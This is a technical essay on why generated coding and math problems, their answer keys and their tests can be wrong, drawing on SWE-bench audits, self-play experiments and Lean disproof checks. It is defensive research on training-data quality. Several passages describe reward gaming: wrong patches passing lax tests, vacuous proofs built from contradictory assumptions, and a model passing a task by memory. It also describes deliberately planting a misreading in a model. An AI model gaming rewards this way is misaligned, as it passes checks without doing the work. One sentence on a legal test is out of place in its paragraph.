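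In this case, checking the output as well as the input would have exposed the error, because 0 is not an allowed length. Comparing several correct solutions, as Chambon and colleagues do, also helps. It misses an invalid input only when all the solutions handle it the same way, and such an input is less likely to make a correct program lose its reward. But selecting tests that separate the reference from faulty programs could favor invalid tests, because programs often behave differently on forbidden inputs.

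### Failing on the broken code and passing on the fix

Problems from software projects start with code that has a bug or lacks a feature. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports. One group of tests must fail on the original code and pass after a correct fix. A second group must pass before and after the fix, to check that it has not broken anything else.

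Requiring the tests to fail on the original code adds information because that code is known to be wrong. A test that always passes cannot meet this requirement. But the original code is only one wrong program, and it is often easier to reject than a half-finished fix.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) have a model plant bugs in real projects and then train the same model to repair them. To propose a bug, the model submits one patch that introduces it and another that removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. It also supplies a script that runs the tests, a list of the test files, and a parser that turns the test output into a pass or fail for each test.

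The filter first checks that the listed test files exist in the original project and include every file that the weakening patch changes. The parser must read the results reliably, and enough tests must pass on the original code. The bug must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail. Some of those tests must pass again once the weakening patch is in place, which confirms that the patch hides at least part of the bug. A proposal that fails any of these checks gives the generator a reward of −1.

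The last check is inverse mutation testing. Ordinary mutation testing plants small faults in correct code to see whether the tests detect them. The inverse version starts from the broken code, restores one changed file to its correct form, and runs the original tests. If at least one failing test now passes, that file contributed to the bug. The filter repeats this for each changed file and rejects the proposal if restoring any one of them fixes no failing test. This stops the generator from using harmless edits to meet the minimum number of changed files.

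The check can also reject a valid bug. Suppose the only failing test needs one function from file A and another from file B, and the bug removes both. Restoring either file alone leaves the test failing, so neither file appears to contribute to the failure. The bug would pass the check only if other tests depended on each file separately. The check may therefore discard some bugs whose parts depend on each other, which are among the more realistic ones.

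Wei and colleagues avoid one common source of over-strict tests by giving the solver the removed tests as its problem statement, so it can see exactly which names and outputs the tests require. However, none of the checks runs the tests on a wrong repair. If the visible tests cover only two inputs, a patch that handles just those two can earn the full reward.

### Lax tests that meet both requirements

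*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) examines model-written tests for real bugs. In one of these bugs, the symbolic mathematics library SymPy left out brackets around certain denominators when it printed a formula, which changed the formula's meaning. The reference patch corrected the rule for adding brackets. A plausible but wrong patch instead simplified the formula before printing, which hid the fault in the reported case.

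A rigorous test checked the exact printed text for two formulas, and only the reference patch passed. A lax test checked only that the text differed from the known wrong version, so both the reference patch and the wrong patch passed. A third test, misaligned with the correct behaviour, required the simplified formula, so the wrong patch passed and the reference patch failed. All three tests failed on the original code.

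Running the reference patch exposes the misaligned test but not the lax one. In the study, four systems produced 1,578 tests, and 474 of them (30%) did not meet the requirement to fail before the reference patch and pass after it. The check is therefore useful, particularly because a repair model's success rate fell from 44.5% to 40.9% when it received these tests as guidance.

To find lax tests among the other 1,104, the researchers had a model rewrite each reference patch into several plausible but wrong ones. They ran these against both the generated test and the project's own test, and measured the share that passed the first but failed the second. They labelled a test lax if this share was at least 20.2%, the median. Half of the tests are therefore lax by definition, so the study doesn't estimate how common lax tests are. It does show that rigorous tests helped the repair model more,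 raising its success rate from 67.3% to 75.8%, while lax tests raised it only to 69.5%.

The tests in this experiment served as guidance and did not decide the reward. Another part of the study suggests that lax tests could have done harm if they had been used to decide it. There, a model wrote a patch and a test together, and 166 of its patches were wrong. In 80 of those cases, the test met the standard check, failing on the original code and passing on the reference patch, but the model's wrong patch passed the test too. A training system that relied on this check would have admitted these tests and rewarded the wrong patches.

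Deliberately wrong patches would make a good extra check before training, as long as something independent confirms they are wrong, as the project's own tests did here. For new problems without such tests, the researchers' system compares each version of a test with the previous one. This can show that the test has become stricter, but not that it is strict in the right way.

### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

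Tests that people wrote for real projects have the same weaknesses. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems, each of which passed a review by three experts. OpenAI later re-examined 138 of them that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). That rate does not apply to the full benchmark because OpenAI selected problems that were difficult for o3, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

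In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one specific implementation. For example, the tests for a change to the code-checking tool Pylint imported a function, `get_annotation`, whose name wasn't in the problem statement. A solver that fixed the fault with a differently named function failed before the tests started. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the statement. One SymPy patch fixed three faults and its tests covered all three, but the statement described only one.

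OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the evidence for the estimate, mentioned earlier, that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken. An automated filter examined the problem statements, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 problems. Models with access to the code then investigated each flagged problem several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 of the 731 problems (27.4%) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem, and their reviews put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

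The faults were over-strict tests, problem statements that omitted requirements, misleading problem statements, and tests that covered too little. The two reviews differed most on how often tests covered too little. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems, compared with 4.1% in the model-led review. Reviewers looked only at flagged problems, so the estimate leaves out any faults that the first filter missed.

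Roughly three in ten of the 731 problems were broken, even though every problem had a reference patch that passed its tests. This is the share of broken problems left after filtering. Calculating the filter's false-accept rate would also require knowing how many broken problems the check had removed. The share does not carry over directly to generated problems, because people wrote these tests and patches.

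In these projects, the tests and the reference patch usually come from the same pull request, the bundle of changes that a developer submits for approval. As OpenAI points out, the developer writes the tests to confirm that particular change, not to define what every correct solution must do. The patch naturally passes these tests. The tests depend on the solution in the same way when one model writes both for a new problem.

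Independent patches would be a better control, but software projects rarely have more than one. Patches written by earlier models are a partial substitute. Ding and colleagues used 59 of them to check whether cutting off network access during testing would cause rejections, and found none. If the patches count as independent, the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 5%, and ruling out a rate of 3% would take 99 patches without a rejection. These patches were also available only because they had already passed the benchmark's tests, so they can reveal strictness that a new set-up introduces, but not strictness in the original tests.

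A pass by a strong solver does not prove that a problem is sound. The best model in OpenAI's account passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30% of the problems are broken, the broken problems it passed must make up at least 10% of the full set. Lax tests explain some of these passes, and memory can explain others. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem statement did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

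## What if one model writes both the problem and its reference solution?

When one model writes both the problem statement and the reference solution, the same misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose a generator takes "at most 7" to mean "less than 7". It writes the statement "count the prices that are at most 7" and a program that counts the prices below 7. For the prices 3, 7, 7 and 9, the program returns 1, but the correct answer is 3. Repeated runs and tests built from the program's own output can't expose the mistake, because they only compare the program with itself.

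A misreading that the generator and solver share does more harm than a random error in the answer key. In many training loops they are the same model, so the solver will often repeat the generator's mistake and earn a reward for it.

### Planting a misreading

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju tested this in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* by teaching a model misreadings that they could track. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on examples that treated "at most n" as "less than n". They also taught it to count from zero when finding "the k-th smallest" number, so that it took the second smallest of 10, 20 and 30 to be 30. The examples included worked answers and programs containing the mistakes. A strongly trained version of the model misread "at most" in about 92% of test answers, and a weakly trained version did so in about 75%.

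In each round of the loop, the generator received 3,000 requests. For each one, it wrote a one-sentence statement, a program to carry it out, and an input for the program. The solver saw the statement and the input, but not the program, and made eight attempts. The system kept a problem if one to seven attempts matched the answer key, and trained the model on some of the matching attempts.

The researchers compared keys taken from the output of the generator's own program with keys taken from the output of a program that the original model, from before the planting, wrote for the same statement. A control run trained only on other topics. They measured the effect on 100 new questions in which the limit itself appears in the list, so that the correct count differs from the mistaken one.

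They audited the generator's programs in three rounds. In all 1,302 "at most" problems they could check, the program output the mistaken count. The table shows the share of correct answers to the new questions before training and after three rounds.

| Run | Before | Generator's own key | Original model's key | Other topics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, run 1 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 2% |
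| Strong planting, run 2 | 3% | 1% | 28% | 2% |
| Weak planting, run 1 | 5% | 2% | 23% | 4% |
| Weak planting, run 2 | 5% | 3% | 29% | 4% |

Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the result for the generator's own key was almost guaranteed, because they had trained the generator to write the mistake into its programs. The result confirms that executing the programs cannot remove such a mistake, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary generators make one. Training on the mistaken key also didn't always strengthen the misreading. The share of answers with this mistake rose from 75% to 83% and 88% in the weak runs, but fell to 81% in the strong runs as other wrong answers replaced them.

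The independent key worked much better, but the researchers knew in advance that the original model did not share the planted habit. Developers who don't know what their generator misunderstands cannot choose a second model this way, so the result is an upper bound on how well an independent key would work for them. Even the original model counted from zero in 5–8% of the "k-th smallest" problems in the strong runs and 26–34% in the weak ones.

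The one-to-seven rule could also discard sound problems with correct keys, because it rejects any problem the solver never solves, just as it would an impossible one. In the first round of one strong run, the independent key was right for 395 of 428 "k-th smallest" problems, but the solver got them wrong so consistently that only one problem on this topic passed. After six rounds, the share of mistaken answers had fallen only from 100% to 96%.

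### Corrections that cause new errors

Learning to include the limit also led the model to count too many items. In 50 further questions, the limit did not appear in the list, so the old misreading gave the right count. In the longest run, correct answers to the original 100 questions reached 88% after six rounds, while the share of answers to the further questions that were too high rose from 7% to 46%. In one attempt, the model listed 17 among the prices that were at most 16.

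The training problems may explain this. Of 10,924 "at most" problems, only four had a price list that didn't include the limit itself. The corrections therefore fitted both the true rule and a rule of counting up to the nearest price at or above the limit. Of 840 training solutions whose lists the researchers could read, 95 used faulty reasoning, including a price above the limit but still reaching the right total. The shortage of problems without the limit in the list is partly a product of the experiment, because the planted examples always included it. A validity filter would not have fixed the shortage, because a set of valid problems can still leave out a whole type of case.

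Chauhan and colleagues tried to fill the gap by asking the generator for lists without the limit. In all 2,061 problems that they could check, the list still contained the limit. The generator often moved the request into the problem statement instead. In some problems, it wrote that n does not appear in the list even though the list contained n, which makes the problem ill-posed. In others, it added that "the cap value itself does not count", which makes the mistaken count correct.

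An independent program does not help with such problems, because its author works from the altered statement. For many of them, it gave the same count as the generator's program. The researchers had assumed that matching counts meant the list did not contain the limit, but every list selected this way did contain it. One line of code could have checked for the limit directly.

The wording of the request seems to have prompted these rewrites. The misreading did not cause them, because the original model made similar changes when given the same requests. It left the limit out of 27% of its checkable problems, and it added a similar condition or redefinition to 67 of the 124 statements that kept the limit.

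These results are evidence against a filter that only requires two programs to agree. On the ordinary "at most" topics, it would have discarded nearly every problem, including those that could have corrected the misreading. On the added topics, it would have kept mainly problems with altered statements.

### When the program is the problem statement

When the solver only has to predict what a given program prints, a shared misreading cannot corrupt the answer key, because the key comes from running the program. Chauhan and colleagues used such questions to test whether execution could correct two mistakes the original model made about Python. Python rounds ties to the nearest even number, so 54.5 becomes 54, but the model usually answered 55. Python also rounds whole-number division down, so −7 // 2 is −4, but the model often rounded towards zero and answered −3.

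| Share of mistaken answers (two runs) | Rounding | Division and remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61%, 62% | 41%, 42% |
| Key from execution | 4%, 4% | 10%, 6% |
| Generator's unchecked prediction as key | 67%, 42% | 36%, 23% |
| No problems that expose the mistake | 37%, 56% | 33%, 39% |

Execution clearly corrected both mistakes, and in every run it did much better than the generator's unchecked predictions. A stricter filter, which kept a problem only if the generator had predicted its output correctly, also worked, leaving 5–19% of answers wrong. But in the first round of one run it rejected 43% of the problems unrelated to either mistake, because the small generator often mispredicted the outputs of its own programs.

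Side effects appeared here too. The remainder of −90 divided by 9 is 0, but after training with executed keys the model often answered 9. It gave the divisor as the remainder in 29–38% of attempts at such questions, compared with 10% before training. A control run that never saw the relevant problems reached 19%, so the executed keys cannot be the only cause.

### Writing a second program from the same statement

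When the statement describes the task in words, a second program can check the first. Software engineers call this differential testing. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes feeding machine-generated C programs to several compilers. If the compiled programs behaved differently, one of the compilers might have a bug. If they all ran to completion with the same output, the system discarded the test, but this agreement did not count as proof that the output was right.

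McKeeman also warns that two different outputs can both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. Similarly, two programs written for a generated problem may produce different outputs because the problem statement is ambiguous. A mismatch is a reason to examine the problem, but it does not show which part is faulty.

An answer key requires the stronger assumption that agreement makes an answer trustworthy. This holds only if separately written programs rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested a form of this assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million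 more and compared its outputs with those of a trusted program.

The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

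Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found two reasons for the joint failures. Sometimes the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, and sometimes they had made different errors that affected the same difficult inputs. If two programs fail on the same input but give different outputs, a filter that compares them still detects the failure. It misses only identical wrong outputs, so counts of joint failures overstate how many errors it would miss.

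Programs written by AI agents also tend to fail on the same tests. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 such tests were expected. The main cause was that many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which can be much smaller. Changing the language or the agent did not reliably prevent this. Even so, majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

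### Errors shared between models

A second model is a better check than a second attempt by the same model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 contest problems. When one model wrote three programs, majority voting among them achieved 27% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The share was 44% when the three programs came from at least two models. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures coincided more strongly on boundary cases, such as the largest allowed input, which are the only cases where a misreading of "at most" shows up.

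Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, which bears more directly on answer keys. Across 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an average of 87% on a legal test.

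The two larger studies had conflicting results for stronger models. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies, while Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from stronger models were less likely to fail the same tests as other models' programs. Faulty benchmark keys could explain part of the difference, because when a key is wrong, accurate models may agree on the right answer and appear to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question that four models all answered D when the key was B, and lists faulty questions as one possible cause of such agreement. The programming study is closer to writing reference solutions, but it did not include the strongest models of its time.

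Filtering by agreement between two models works less well when the models make the same errors. Suppose two models each write a program for every problem, each gets 10% of the problems wrong, and they always produce the same wrong output when both are wrong. A filter keeps the problems on which they agree. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 1% of problems and both are right on 81%, so about 1.2% of the kept problems have a wrong reference answer. If the second model is wrong on 60% of the problems that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 6% and both are right on 86%, so about 6.5% of the kept problems have a wrong answer, compared with 10% before filtering. The filter also discards only 8% of problems when errors are shared, compared with 18% when they are independent, so a low rate of disagreement can give a false impression of quality.

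### Tests written after the code

Models can also copy a mistake from code into tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty model-written programs and asked five models to write tests for them. Tests based only on the task description detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program detected about 14%. The researchers had selected faults that were hard to detect, so both rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary faults, but the gap appeared for all five models.

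When the prompt already contained the code, adding the task description raised detection by only about 2 percentage points, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their tests did not close the gap, and the number of tests and the share of the code they ran did not explain it. Tests written from the description alone were often less likely to reach the faulty behaviour but detected more faults, probably because the other tests more often expected the wrong output. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that judging tests by whether they pass and how much code they run rewards this kind of error.

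A pipeline can avoid copying the reference solution's faults into the tests by having a model write the expected outputs from the problem statement before it sees any code. In a small study of ten real bugs, *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) found that checks written this way matched the stated requirement more closely than they matched the program's actual behaviour. The pipeline can then run the reference solution and examine every mismatch with the expected outputs, instead of overwriting them as Zhang and colleagues' pipeline does. But a model that misreads "at most" in the statement when it writes the program may well misread it again when it writes the tests.

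## How can an unsolvable problem be told from a hard one?

When a solver fails every attempt at a problem, the problem may be impossible or only difficult. A trustworthy reference solution would show that it is solvable, but many generated problems have none. Developers can build the problem from a solution, search exhaustively for one, have a strong solver attempt the problem, ask a model whether it is solvable, or try to prove or disprove it formally. These checks differ greatly in how many difficult but valid problems they throw away.

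### Starting from a solution, or searching for one

A generator can guarantee that a problem is solvable by building it from a known solution. In Countdown arithmetic, the solver must combine a few numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. A program can pick 26, 4 and 2, compute (26 − 4) × 2 = 44, and give the solver only the numbers and the target. Absolute Zero's find-an-input problems work the same way, since the generator's own input is a solution. The method is limited to problems that can be built this way.

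If the generator writes both the numbers and the target of an arithmetic puzzle, a program can check whether it is solvable by trying every expression. Three numbers, each used once, allow at most 192 expressions (6 orders, 2 ways to place the brackets and 16 choices of operations), and four numbers allow 7,680. Allen and Stäblein used such a search in *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a 2026 student project at Stanford, to check problems that one copy of a very small model wrote for another. A typical problem was to make 83 from 11, 39 and 65, which is impossible. After fine-tuning on about 400,000 examples, the generator almost always got the format right, but only about 20% of its problems had a solution. Allen and Stäblein suggest that writing a solvable problem effectively requires solving it. That is true when the generator has to name the target itself, but if it wrote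 an expression and a program computed the target, every problem would be solvable.

Exhaustive search correctly determines whether a problem is solvable as encoded, but the encoding may differ from the problem statement. Allen and Stäblein's search allows fractions in intermediate steps, so it would accept the problem of making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, whose only solution is 8 / (3 − 8/3). If the statement allowed only whole numbers at each step, the problem would be impossible. The computation needed also grows quickly, with about 31 million possible expressions for six numbers. Most mathematics problems have no finite list of candidate solutions to search.

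Even when the solvability check is perfect, the surrounding software can discard valid problems. Allen and Stäblein's training code required batch sizes in multiples of eight, so it discarded any solvable problems beyond the last full multiple. When fewer than eight of the 16 proposals were solvable, it discarded them all. Before they fixed this fault, no generated problem reached the solver on 71% of training steps.

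### Dropping problems that no attempt solves

For larger domains, the usual check is to let a strong solver make k attempts and drop the problem if none matches the answer key. Suppose a valid problem has solve rate s. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − s, so if the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability

(1 − s)^k.

A check that discards problems the model never solves will also discard some valid ones. If the model solves a valid problem in 2% of attempts, the probability that 16 attempts all fail is 0.98^16 ≈ 0.72, so the check wrongly discards about 72% of valid problems with that solve rate.

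| Solve rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 85.1% | 72.4% | 27.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 72.6% | 27.7% |

A filter that discards every problem the model never solves needs 149 attempts per problem to keep 95% of those with a 2% solve rate. A pool's average solve rate can also make the loss look smaller than it is. If every problem had a solve rate of 10%, a filter using 16 attempts would lose 18.5% of them. If half had a rate of 19.8% and half had a rate of 0.2%, the average would still be 10%, but the filter would lose about 50%.

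A model's failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that the problem is broken when valid problems are also hard for it. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, took 20 Lean statements that they had shown to be unprovable and corrected them by hand. Two small provers, models trained to write Lean proofs, solved none of the originals. One solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two, so they still failed on 85% and 90% of them. If half the statements in a pool were broken and the provers failed at these rates, failure by one of them would raise the probability that a statement was broken from 50% to only 53% or 54%.

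Even a large number of attempts can miss solvable problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ordinary reinforcement learning on 3,323 Lean statements used about four million proof attempts, or roughly 1,200 per statement, and left 1,346 statements unproved. A solver that also trained on generated problems later proved almost 10% of these. Dropping every statement the first solver failed to prove would have discarded about 130 that were provable.

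Using a stronger solver helps separate hard problems from unsolvable ones more than giving a weak solver extra attempts. If a weak model solves a problem 1% of the time and a strong one 20%, the chance that all 16 attempts fail is 85% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one. *Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models by the French company Mistral, describes a two-stage filter based on this idea. Mistral's existing model first made 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, and the team removed problems that it never solved or solved too often. They trained a second model on the rest, and it made 16 new attempts at every original problem, including those rejected in the first stage. The team reasoned that the first model alone would have mistaken many difficult problems for unsolvable ones.

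Format checks cut the collection from 699,000 problems to 501,000, and the last step removed 92% of those, leaving 38,000. The published counts do not separate the removed problems that were too easy from those that no attempt solved.

### When a solved problem is still invalid

A match with the answer key does not prove that a problem is valid, because the solver may have guessed. Suppose a broken problem has a one-digit key that each attempt matches by luck with probability 10%. The chance of at least one match in k attempts is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 57% for eight attempts and 81% for 16. Allowing more attempts therefore keeps more of the hard valid problems but also lets through more broken ones with guessable keys.

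Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, drop problems that strong models never solve, since these may be impossible. To catch guessable problems, they also drop any that small models answer correctly in at least one of eight tries without writing out their reasoning. This removes many guessable problems, including some valid ones. A valid problem whose answer a small model guesses one time in ten has a 57% chance of being removed, and a yes-or-no question is almost certain to be.

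A solver can also match a wrong key by making the mistake that produced it. Mistral's team tries to catch wrong keys by dropping a problem if most of the 16 attempts give the same final answer and that answer differs from the key. The rule is sensible when the solver is usually right. It misses a wrong key if the solver makes the same mistake, or if its answers are too scattered to form a majority.

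The consensus rule also rejects valid problems that often lead solvers to the same wrong answer. Suppose 70% of attempts make the same mistake and 10% find the correct answer. Dropping only the problems that no attempt solves would lose such a problem 18.5% of the time. The consensus rule would lose it about 93% of the time, because at least nine of the 16 attempts will usually agree on the wrong answer. These problems may be particularly useful for training, since they reward the solver for avoiding a mistake it usually makes.

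For programming problems, Mistral's team instead corrects the answer key. When the collected solutions largely agree on a test's output but none matches the expected output, the team replaces it with the most common one. This keeps the problem but, like Wu and colleagues' voting, can put an error shared by the solutions into the answer key.

### Asking a model whether a problem is solvable

A method that takes less compute is to show a model the problem and ask whether it is solvable. *FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems written by people. The filter used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model. The problems all have known answers, so nearly every rejection must be a false reject.

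| Difficulty level | Problems | Judged solvable | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 37 | 14% |
| 2 | 90 | 75 | 17% |
| 3 | 105 | 81 | 23% |
| 4 | 128 | 88 | 31% |
| 5 | 134 | 68 | 49% |
| All | 500 | 349 | 30% |

The same model scores 83.6% on the full MATH test, so it can solve many problems that it judges unsolvable. For problems with a reliable answer key, checking one attempt by the model against the key would have discarded fewer problems than asking the model whether they were solvable.

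The test cannot measure false accepts, because the 500 problems include essentially no unsolvable ones. The filter's rejection rate is also a poor estimate of how many generated problems are invalid. Seegmiller and colleagues applied the filter to 150,000 problems that a larger model had written by making existing ones more complex, and it kept 70,000, or 47%. At most two thirds of the 150,000 were valid if the filter accepts valid generated problems at its overall MATH rate of 70%, but up to 92% could have been valid if it accepts them at its rate for the hardest MATH level.

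Filtering did not improve training either. Seegmiller and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the problems, with one worked solution for each. The model averaged 73.0% on two mathematics tests after training on all 150,000 problems and 71.2% after training on the 70,000 that passed the filter. Part of that loss came from having fewer problems, but filtering still gave no advantage when both sets were cut to 45,000 (69.4% filtered, 69.6% unfiltered). The best result, 73.7%, came from keeping every problem and using the majority answer among three solutions to choose which solution to train on.

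These results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions. They do not show that unsolvable problems are harmless in reinforcement learning, where a bad answer key means the wrong attempts can be rewarded. A stronger judge would probably also reject fewer valid problems. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a solvability filter does not necessarily help just because it removes many problems.

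Models can also fail to detect that a statement is false. *AI4SLT* (2026), about a project to formalize statistical learning theory in Lean, describes three false statements that an AI agent did not catch in several rounds of review. The agent kept returning unfinished proofs and proposing larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples.

### Proving the statement or its negation

A prover can try to show that a Lean statement has no proof by proving its negation. For example, "n² is greater than n for every whole number n" fails at n = 1, which proves the negation. Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies proofs, checks the disproof, so a sound disproof cannot rule out a provable statement. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses this method to sort statements into proved, refuted, and inconclusive, where inconclusive means the prover found neither a proof nor a disproof.

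The negation has to cover the whole statement, including its assumptions. A typical theorem has the form "whenever A holds, C holds". Its negation is "there is a case in which A holds and C fails". Negating only the conclusion gives "whenever A holds, C fails". If A can never hold, both "whenever" statements are true, so a proof of the second does not refute the first. The prover instructions in *h1* (2026) recommend putting the entire theorem, including every assumption, inside the negation.

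*Ax-Prover* (2025) gives an example in which the narrower negation works. A model had translated an ordinary mathematics problem into a Lean statement that four different single-digit primes sum to 190. The prover kept the assumptions and proved that the sum is not 190. Since 2, 3, 5 and 7 satisfy the assumptions and sum to 17, the original statement is false. Without an example that satisfies the assumptions, the same kind of proof would not have shown that the statement was false.

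A few statements, such as the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms. Most inconclusive cases, however, arise because the prover was too weak or ran out of time. *FaithformBench* allows two attempts to prove a statement and two to disprove it, so a true statement that the prover proves in 20% of attempts remains inconclusive 64% of the time. The instructions in *h1* warn against treating a failed proof as evidence that the statement is false. *AI4SLT* makes better use of repeated failures by recommending that people recheck the statement.

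*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) reports how often a prover reached neither a proof nor a disproof in a physics project. Of 220 submissions to the prover, Aristotle, 111 (50%) were proved, 28 (13%) were disproved, and 81 (37%) had neither result. Proofs took a median of 9 minutes and disproofs 29 minutes, but unfinished submissions took 5.6 hours, so the inconclusive cases probably used most of the computing time. The submissions were lemmas for one project, often corrected and resubmitted, so the percentages do not apply to generated training problems.

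Audits of existing collections give a lower bound on the number of false statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues automatically searched 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks for counterexamples and found 79. The versions overlap, so that total is not an error rate. In the largest collection, FormalMath, the search disproved 55 of 5,560 statements, or 1%. The search looks for concrete values that break a theorem, so it can miss false statements whose counterexamples are harder to find.

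Pipelines can also train on false statements. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained the prover AlphaProof on about 80 million Lean statements, which a model had translated from roughly one million natural-language problems. The system randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove each statement and trained it on successes of both kinds, so a mistranslated statement could still be a valid problem. The share of undecided statements fell as training continued, so a filter that dropped unsolved statements early would have discarded many that were later proved or disproved.

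*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* uses formal disproof and a model's judgement to filter its target theorems, which come from translated problems, but does not apply this filter to the generator's new statements. After removing problems that one prover found easy, the researchers had a second prover attempt each statement eight times and its negation eight times. They dropped every statement whose negation it proved at least once, along with those it proved more than twice. They then drew 5,000 of the remaining statements at random, asked GPT-5 mini to label each one solvable, unknown or unsolvable, and removed only the unsolvable ones, leaving 3,323.

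A model labeled a third of the statements false after they had passed a formal check. Some of these probably were false, and the prover had failed to refute them. Removing the easy problems first would also have raised the share of false statements in the pool, because a sound prover never proves one. But some may have been true and difficult, as in the MATH experiment. The researchers do not report how accurate the labels were.

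Keeping the "unknown" statements is reasonable for formal proof. A false statement in the target set wastes attempts but cannot cause a wrong proof to be rewarded, while discarding a true one removes it permanently. The same policy would be riskier for ordinary mathematics problems, where a guess can match an incorrect answer key.

### Statements whose assumptions contradict each other

A provable statement can still be a poor problem. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is vacuously true because there are no such primes. A prover can derive a contradiction from the assumptions and then prove any conclusion, so it earns the reward without doing the mathematics the problem was supposed to require.

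Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a self-contradictory assumption in an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. To say that N is the smallest period of a sequence, one problem assumed that no number below N is a period. But every sequence has period 0, because shifting it by zero places changes nothing. This contradiction allowed a very short proof to solve the problem.

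If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the statement is automatically true, so trying to prove its negation does not catch the defect. Having a solver attempt the problem is worse, because a successful proof seems to confirm that the problem is valid. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a more direct check. Once a proof exists, the system replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory. The developers added the check after a flawed statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics, passed a review that translated it back into ordinary language. Its assumptions about the order and completeness of the list of zeros could not both hold.

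The placeholder check can miss a contradiction in the assumptions if the proof does not use it. A pipeline can also use a prover to try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone, or to look for an example that satisfies them all. Such an example proves that the statement is not vacuous, and the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau project gave one for the 12 assumptions of its main result. If the prover finds neither a contradiction nor an example, it remains unknown whether the assumptions are consistent.

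Statements with a slot for a numerical answer allow another test. If a prover can prove the statement with two different answers, but the original problem has only one, the translation is faulty. Contradictory assumptions can cause this, since they make every answer provable. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applied the test to translations by GPT-5.6 Sol, and two provers together flagged 11 of 626 problems (1.8%). This is also a lower bound, because the test catches a faulty translation only if the provers find both proofs.

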